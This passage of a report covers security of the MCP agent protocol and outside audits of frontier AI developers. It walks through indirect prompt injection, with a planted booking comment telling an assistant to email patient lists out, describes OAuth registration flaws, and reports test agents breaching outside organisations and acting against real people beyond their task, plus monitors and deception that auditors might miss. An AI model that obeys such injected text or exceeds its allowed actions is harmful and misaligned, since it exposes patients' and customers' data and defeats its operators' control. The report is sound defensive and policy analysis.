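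Agents also use these tools for riskier actions than they used to. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 public MCP tools. Tools that make changes, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### The specification of July 2026

MCP's fifth version, dated 28 July 2026, is its largest revision so far, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced beforehand. The main change is that servers no longer need to keep a record of earlier messages. A hospital group, for example, might run twenty copies of its booking server to cope with demand. Under the previous version, a client could start a session with one copy and receive a session number, and a later request failed if it reached a copy that had no record of that number. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows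 how each request now contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

Requests sent over the internet must also name the tool in a header, so the hospital could block every call to a tool that deletes appointments without reading the body of the message. A tool that needs input from the user during a task can now return a request for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer. The database company Supabase wants to use this to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data.

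Optional features are now in extensions with their own version numbers, so the core can stay small. Features that the maintainers plan to remove will keep working for at least twelve months. Even so, programs that relied on sessions need rewriting.

### What conformance shows

A shared suite of conformance tests checks whether MCP SDKs follow the protocol's rules. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, an SDK must pass all the applicable tests to reach Tier 1, the highest of three levels of support, and 80% of them to reach Tier 2. The maintainers of each official SDK run the tests and publish the results, and a working group decides the tier. The Ruby SDK recently reached Tier 1.

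These percentages exclude tests that are disputed, unfinished or for experimental features. A rate below 100% can also be worse for interoperability than it sounds. If two SDKs each pass 80 of 100 tests but fail different ones, there are only 60 that both pass.

Tests for the Model Context Protocol used to lag behind its specification. Programmers wrote code from the specification's English text, and later tests sometimes showed that two "compliant" SDKs behaved differently. Under a newer rule, a change to the protocol's visible behaviour can't become final until there is a test for it. A file must list the check for each mandatory or recommended requirement, or explain why there isn't one.

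The tests cover only visible behavior, meaning what the other side of a connection can observe, such as messages, error codes and sign-in redirects. They can show that the booking server returns appointment times in the right format, but not that the appointments exist or that the reply is free of harmful instructions. The rule also doesn't demand security tests beyond the protocol's own requirements, and a careless developer can build an unsafe server with an SDK that passed every test. A buyer who wants evidence of how an agent behaves under attack needs something like the quarterly tests in AIUC-1.

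### Harmful instructions in correct messages

A stranger could book an appointment on the hospital's website and write in the comments box that the assistant should email the patient list to an outside address. When the secretary later asks the assistant for next week's bookings, the server returns the comment with them. Every message in this exchange follows MCP's rules, but the model may still act on the comment because it processes the secretary's request and the server's reply together and can't reliably distinguish instructions from data.

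This is indirect prompt injection, and the booking data is only one way to deliver it. An attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before anyone uses the tool. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) also mentions servers that behave well until users trust them and then change their behaviour. A compromised agent can also put instructions into messages that other agents read, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) explains. The hospital's assistant could therefore receive a harmful instruction from the transport firm's agent, even though the firm meant no harm.

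Whether such an instruction can steal data depends on what else the assistant can do. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (March 2026) discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The booking server supplies private data and untrusted content (a stranger's comment), and an email server lets the assistant send the data out. Even if neither server is faulty, the danger arises when a user connects both to the same assistant, so testing either one alone would miss it.

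MCP lets a server's developer label each tool, for example as read-only or destructive. The host should assume that an unlabeled tool is destructive. An assistant might run a read-only tool immediately and ask the user before running one that deletes records. But a dishonest developer can label a destructive tool as read-only, so hosts are supposed to distrust labels from unknown servers. Labels also don't help the model resist instructions in the data it reads.

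A more promising idea is to label tools that return untrusted content. After using such a tool, the assistant would need the secretary's approval for any outgoing message. The host would enforce this in ordinary code, so the rule would hold even if the attacker had fooled the model, but the secretary could still approve a message without reading it.

### What researchers found on live servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed measurement of sign-in security in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an MCP greeting, and found 7,973 live servers.

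| How a client gets access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth sign-in | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers in a random selection were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the first row is less alarming than it looks. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected look up more than 5,000 customer records, including names, telephone numbers and addresses.

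OAuth is a common way to give a program access to an account without giving it the password. The user signs in on the service's own page and approves the access, and the service sends a one-time code to the program's return address. The program exchanges the code for a token that lets it use the account. Zhou and colleagues tested this process on 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total.

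On 114 of the servers, anyone could register a new program with any return address. An attacker could register a program with his own address, persuade a user to approve access on the genuine page, and receive the authorization code. On 81 servers, the researchers could also switch off or weaken PKCE, a protection that ties the code to the program that started the sign-in. They tested these weaknesses without taking over real users' accounts and reported the confirmed ones to the vendors.

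All 119 servers tested had a flaw, but they made up only about 5% of the servers with OAuth. The researchers could test only servers that let new programs register automatically, so a high rate of registration flaws is less surprising. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well have been safer.

In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, tested 414 servers by trying their tools and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of these servers, 91.8% had no OAuth, compared with about 70% in the earlier study. The difference may be partly because a tester can try more tools on a server he can access. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. An annual audit would do little for servers that appear and disappear this quickly.

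The registration problem stems partly from MCP's advice. In March 2025 the specification recommended automatic registration, because it spares developers from registering every client by hand. It did not say that servers should accept every return address, but many developers built servers that did. By November 2025 the specification gave priority to another method, which ties a program's identity to a document at a web address, and in July 2026 it formally deprecated automatic registration. The old method still works for now, so servers that use it carelessly remain open to attack until their operators change them.

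### One flaw everywhere, or one repair

Suppose any piece of connecting code has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Among 500 separately written connectors, about 50 will be flawed, and an attacker has to find them one by one. If all 500 connections depend on the same SDK, there is a 10% chance that they all have the flaw and a 90% chance that none do. The expected number of flawed connections is 50 in both cases, but a flaw in the shared SDK affects all 500 at once.

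Sharing code also makes flaws easier to find and repair, because more people examine it and its maintainers can fix it once for all 500 connections. But attackers also have more reason to examine it. If a tenth of the connections haven't received a repair, 50 are still vulnerable, and attackers can learn what to look for from the repair's announcement.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP vulnerabilities in a public catalogue of software flaws by February 2026. Most were rated high or critical, and they affected shared code in SDKs as well as individual servers and clients. The catalogue includes only disclosed flaws, so the true number is probably higher.

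Common protocols also make it easier to find out what went wrong when, for example, an assistant cancels the wrong patient's appointment. According to PPC Land, the July specification standardises the labels that let investigators follow a call from the assistant through the SDK and server to whatever the server calls next. Without these labels, a hospital might have to match timestamps across several companies' logs.

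In some respects MCP standardises too little. Android checks every app's permissions, but *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that each MCP server's developer has to write these checks from scratch. Some write none, and many check permission once and save the result without recording which caller received it, so a second agent may be able to use the permission the user gave to the first. A common permission system would spare thousands of developers from solving this problem separately.

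The critics' argument about timing is stronger. In September 2026, *A2ABreak* reported that A2A had received almost no systematic security analysis, although companies were already using it in supply chains and financial services. A design is hard to change once many products depend on it, as MCP's developers are finding with automatic registration. The case for sharing a design is therefore good for ordinary software flaws, which maintainers can repair. It is weaker for prompt injection, because a new SDK can't make a language model distinguish data from instructions, and every new connection brings in more text that the model might treat as instructions.

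### Whose agent it is

If an agent buys a sofa its owner didn't want, the shop needs to know whose agent it was and what the owner had allowed it to do. Neither MCP nor A2A specifies who should pay for the mistake.

Payment companies have started by working on how to identify agents. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore-based payments company Ant International announced joint work on a "Know-Your-Agent" framework, modelled on the checks that banks make on customers. It would link each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or organisation, according to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. The companies plan to share certification requirements and keep monitoring agents after approving them. Each network will still make its own decisions, so Mastercard could refuse an agent that Visa accepts. Prompt injection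 could still manipulate a correctly identified agent, but the shop would know whom to contact about the purchase.

Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, are developing the Personal Agent Protocol to handle agents' permissions. The Paypers describes how it would work on a shop's website. An agent could begin as a guest and ask about the returns policy. The customer would have to sign in and grant read-only access before the agent could look at an order, and grant write access before it could change the order. If a malicious product review led a read-only agent to try to cancel the order, the shop's system would refuse, but it would not stop the agent from revealing what it had read. The partners, who include Walmart, Shopify and Stripe, had not yet published version 0.1 when they announced the project. Limits on particular actions, such as a $50 spending cap for an agent with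 write access, were only a possible later addition.

NIST is approaching these problems more broadly. Its AI centre, then called CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

- support for standards led by industry, and for American leadership in international standards bodies
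- support for open-source agent protocols that a community develops and maintains
- research on the security and identity of agents

The initiative began with a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Both seek public comment and impose no requirements. NIST also planned meetings from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI, and promised guidelines later. The initiative also aims to secure American dominance in AI, which may make other countries less willing to adopt its results as neutral standards.

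The Agentic AI Foundation announced its first certification, the Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA), on 14 September 2026. Engineers take a supervised multiple-choice exam, which costs $250 and covers MCP's components, messages, permissions and risks. Passing shows employers that an engineer understands the protocol. The certification doesn't involve examining any product, so buyers can't judge the security or behaviour of a vendor's software from a claim that it has "MCP-certified staff".

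### The cost of competing protocols

Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, found so many agent protocols that three share the abbreviation ACP. IBM's connects agents to each other, another connects coding agents to programmers' editing software, and the third, from OpenAI and Stripe, is for commerce. A newer protocol, Agentic Resource Discovery, has authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab". These organisations have a commercial motive, since whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find.

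Some of these protocols do different jobs and can be used together, but those that do the same job create wasted work. If the ten applications and fifty tools all have to support two rival protocols, they need 120 implementations instead of 60. That is still far fewer than 500 connectors, and the total doesn't pass 500 until there are nine rivals. If each product supports only one of two protocols, and the applications and tools each split evenly between them, half of the 500 pairs can't work together.

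A translator can connect two protocols, but it may lose safety information. If one protocol distinguishes read-only from write access and the other records only that someone is signed in, the translator has to refuse some legitimate requests or grant more access than the user intended. Each additional protocol also needs its own security review, and the group of specialists who can do these reviews is fairly small.

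Competition between protocols is useful while nobody knows the best design. Within 20 months, MCP went from no required sign-in to detailed OAuth rules, and then dropped its sessions. Those changes would have been slower if governments or large buyers had made the first version compulsory. The case for agreeing on one standard early is stronger for identity and permissions, where a mistake in translating between protocols can give an agent access that its owner never approved. Visa, Mastercard and Ant have agreed to work towards common principles, but each still has its own protocol for payments by agents.

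## Outside audits of frontier developers, from 2025

Developers often train and use a new language model for months before outsiders test it, and a benchmark of the released product can't show what went wrong during that time. Since 2025, some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have therefore begun to let outsiders examine how the company works as well as what its models do. Such an examination is an audit if it compares the company's claims, systems and practices with stated criteria.

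The change was gradual. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already public. That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described third-party assessments as evaluations of models. By May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledged that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots answering a user. Such tests reveal little about an agent that works alone for hours inside the company.

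### Tests that caused harm

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that serious problems can arise before a product goes on sale. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's tests. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests, and Meta reported incidents with its coding model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

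ITPro also traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations involving one testing firm, Irregular. Sharing a contractor saves money, as sharing a test set does, but a mistake in the contractor's test environment exposes all its customers. It also makes the customers' test results less independent. If one contractor sets up test networks for three companies in the same way, and all three report that their agents stayed inside, the reports are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

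Government testers have had the same problem. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It could resume most of its testing by the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An audit of a developer therefore has to cover its testing arrangements, including any contractor's, and somebody has to check the auditor's arrangements too.

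OpenAI says it has changed its practices since July. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use that involves tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. Outsiders can't confirm any of this by testing the public version of ChatGPT.

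### How an audit of a model can mislead

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for auditing whole companies. They argue that an auditor can be right about a model and still reach the wrong conclusion about its developer. For example, an auditor may find that a company's public chatbot refuses to help with cyber attacks, while the company's engineers use a version without those refusals and with access to internal computers. The public version may also behave differently next month if the company connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. And a thief who copies the model from a poorly guarded server can run it without the public version's safeguards.

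Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They include hardware because records of computing use can reveal a training run that the company hasn't mentioned. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as chatbot addiction. By their reading, California's and New York's frontier AI laws fully cover only information security, while the EU's code of practice fully covers all of these except social harms.

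### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" could mean a three-week test or a permanent team of inspectors, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much to rely on a finding.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside, and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new kinds of cyber attack | Practice that differs from the documents |
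| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, safety cases, incident records, staff in several departments | The company's own test results are repeatable, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
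| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and sites visited at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a company requires its head of security to approve every model before it goes to customers. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the rule and asks whether the company follows it. At AAL-2, the auditor picks some past releases, asks for the approvals and interviews the people involved. At AAL-3, the auditor sees each approval as it happens. At AAL-4, several teams consider that the company may have forged the records, and they share no tools or suppliers that could mislead them all. That last condition is useful well below AAL-4, as the problem with a shared testing contractor shows.

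When the paper appeared in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. It said AAL-2 could be possible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in early and late 2027. It recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Even the highest figure is small for a company with billions in revenue, so cost is a poor excuse for refusing an audit, and exposure of company secrets is a more reasonable concern.

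The paper also proposes accrediting auditors in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities such as biology or security. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, would inspect their work and could withdraw accreditation. The government would approve the non-profit's standards. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Their experience makes the paper's description of what auditors need more credible, but their interest in the outcome is a reason for some caution about its claim that the world needs more auditors.

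### What laws and pledges require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims, but concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for outside assessment. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

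Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside audits. Its SB 315 provides for them annually from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct.

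At the federal level, companies have only promised to undergo outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists its four commitments. Each company must have strong internal controls on its models, give an internal team the power to apply them, hire an outside auditor to check both, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. Each company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence.

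The accord is voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then didn't have one. The commission would find it harder to act against a company that hired a lenient auditor, because that company would have kept its promise. A board committee can be a real check. The chair of OpenAI's testified that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that still doubts how independently OpenAI's non-profit oversees the company.

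### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. OpenAI had already tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and their OpenAI laptops stayed in the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators haven't verified this. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a short summary.

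On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms that the blogger thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash marks a detail missing from those terms.

| Evaluator | Question | What it may see | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Four months, six people | Two reports, with possible redactions |
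| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce bad behaviour that its tests missed? | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | – | – |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour? | Selected models, the tests and results, safety case documents, some researchers | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
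| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings show about problems in training? | Model internals | – | General findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These evaluators can see far more than anyone testing a public chatbot, but much less than an employee can. No law required OpenAI to give them this access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that nobody can read OpenAI's internal messages and that the evaluators have very narrow scopes. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, a condition that employees with something embarrassing to report are the least likely to accept.

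Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants, according to thezvi. He adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

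The rules on publication seem to be improving. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from their summary. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

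Information from conversations is still a weak point. If an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined a request and explain how this limits the report, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

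The four projects have some of the access of an AAL-2 audit but a narrower scope. An AAL-2 audit would examine how the company makes decisions, whereas each project starts from a technical question that OpenAI has agreed to.

Other developers have also used outside evaluators. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September and ran two wider risk assessment exercises during 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it used a range of outside testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. Of those three, only xAI has signed the White House accord. In November, Business Standard reported that much safety testing still happens inside the companies.

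### What auditors should check against

Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have no comparable rules for checking a claim that a company "monitors its agents". OpenAI, for example, says it monitors every internal use of its models with tools. An auditor could list all such uses from the computing records and look for monitoring logs. If only 400 of 412 uses have logs, the statement is false. If all 412 have logs but the monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions, the auditor can report that figure but can't say whether it is good enough until somebody sets a limit.

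On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out a plan to fill this gap. According to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and several of the practices for managing them haven't kept up. AISI wants to work out good technical practice with developers and other governments first, which could later inform formal standards. It isn't asking for legal requirements. The UK has also agreed with Canada to develop compatible security standards that each can recognise, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

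Starting with best practice avoids fixing a method that may soon be out of date, and Europe's experience with the AI Act shows how long formal standards take. But companies can ignore advice they find expensive. Illinois's first audits are also little more than a year away. If no accepted criteria exist by then, each auditor will have to choose its own, and companies will have good reason to pick the auditor with the easiest criteria.

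In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, where developers can agree on common practice. Brundage and colleagues treat its work as an emerging industry standard that auditors could use. Common rules would make it harder for one company to lower its standard unnoticed, but auditors who relied on them alone would be judging companies by rules those companies had written. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a separate standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and wanted the body to resemble the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called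 for common measurements and incident reporting across countries.

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, listed ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. They include limiting agents to approved network connections, being able to stop them quickly, and assessing the risks before a test begins, each of which an auditor could check.

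The agencies also define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Companies need a shared definition for their incident counts to be comparable, but under this one an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed. A company whose agent deleted files after following instructions on a web page could therefore report no control incident. Auditors would have to count successful attacks separately.

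### The company chooses and pays

The accord's weakest point is that a company can choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false pollution reports in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

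An auditor's need to protect its reputation gives some protection in the meantime. METR publicly disclosed OpenAI's power of approval in June, and METR would lose much of its value to the public if it began hiding bad results. But a company can still avoid bad results from an honest auditor by limiting what the audit covers. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI agreed to something narrower. Standard terms should therefore specify who sets the scope, as well as who pays.

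### Too few auditors

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, to work on one group of related questions. Doing the same at ten developers every year would take 20 people full-time, and covering five such groups of questions would take 100, all with skills that developers pay very well for. People also move between auditors and developers. One person who worked on the *Trust but Verify* report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI.

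Supporters of auditing answer that demand for audits will produce more auditors, as it did in accounting, and that lead auditors can bring in specialists for biology or security. This is plausible over ten years. If Illinois or another state needs dozens of teams by 2028, many of them will be inexperienced, so it would be safer to start by examining a few of the largest developers well.

### Findings that expire

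Brundage and colleagues admit that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. In the summer pilot, for example, METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The problem is greater for a yearly audit, since a developer may release several models between visits.

The proposed solution is to check different things at different intervals. Once a year, auditors could examine how the company makes decisions. They could look again after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for daily changes in settings. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they changed. For example, a finding that an agent can't reach the internet would lapse when the company gave it a web browser. This works only if the company has to tell the auditor about such changes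 or the auditor can see them directly.

### Audits that become paperwork

An auditor under pressure may check only that documents exist. Whether an audit goes beyond this depends largely on who chooses the evidence. If a company skipped its own safety review in 10% of its release decisions, an auditor who picked 20 decisions at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one violation. If the company picked the 20, the auditor might find none. AAL-2 audits also repeat a sample of the company's tests, which makes it much harder for the company to pass with tidy documents alone.

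Paperwork has some value, because a company that has to write down who can stop a training run may discover that nobody has that authority. It becomes harmful when customers or regulators take a finding that the documents are in order to mean that the models are safe.

### Inspectors or lawsuits instead

Some people would rather have government inspectors than private auditors. An inspector doesn't depend on the company for business and, with the right law, can demand access instead of negotiating it. Government evaluators also have national-security expertise, as the AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024. An inspector who visits every developer might also notice that several of them depend on the same testing contractor, which auditors bound by separate confidentiality agreements could easily miss.

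Today's government institutes are far from this. AISI cannot approve or ban a model, and its access to new ones still depends on the developers and on Washington. In October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Inspectors can also face political pressure to be lenient with an important industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a public body supervise private auditors. This would combine commercial expertise with some public authority, but only if the body is willing to withdraw accreditation from an auditor the industry likes.

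Others would let companies decide how to be safe and make them pay for any damage they cause. A developer that expects to pay will buy whatever precautions are worth their cost, perhaps including an audit. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. It saves $200 million on average, so a company that is fully liable will pay for it.

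This reasoning fails for damage larger than the company can pay. If a precaution at the same price lowers the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, it is again worth $200 million to society. But a company with $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $10 million to it. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and the victims have to show what caused it, when often only the company has the records they need.

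Audits can help with the second problem. The Cato Institute argues that audit reports would let courts tell recklessness from a genuine accident or a gap in existing best practice. A report that warned of a fault months before an accident would be powerful evidence against a company that ignored it. But if a favourable audit protected a company from being sued, as certification would have done under the original version of SB 813, the company would gain most from choosing the least demanding auditor. Its customers would then lose both a reliable audit and the right to compensation.
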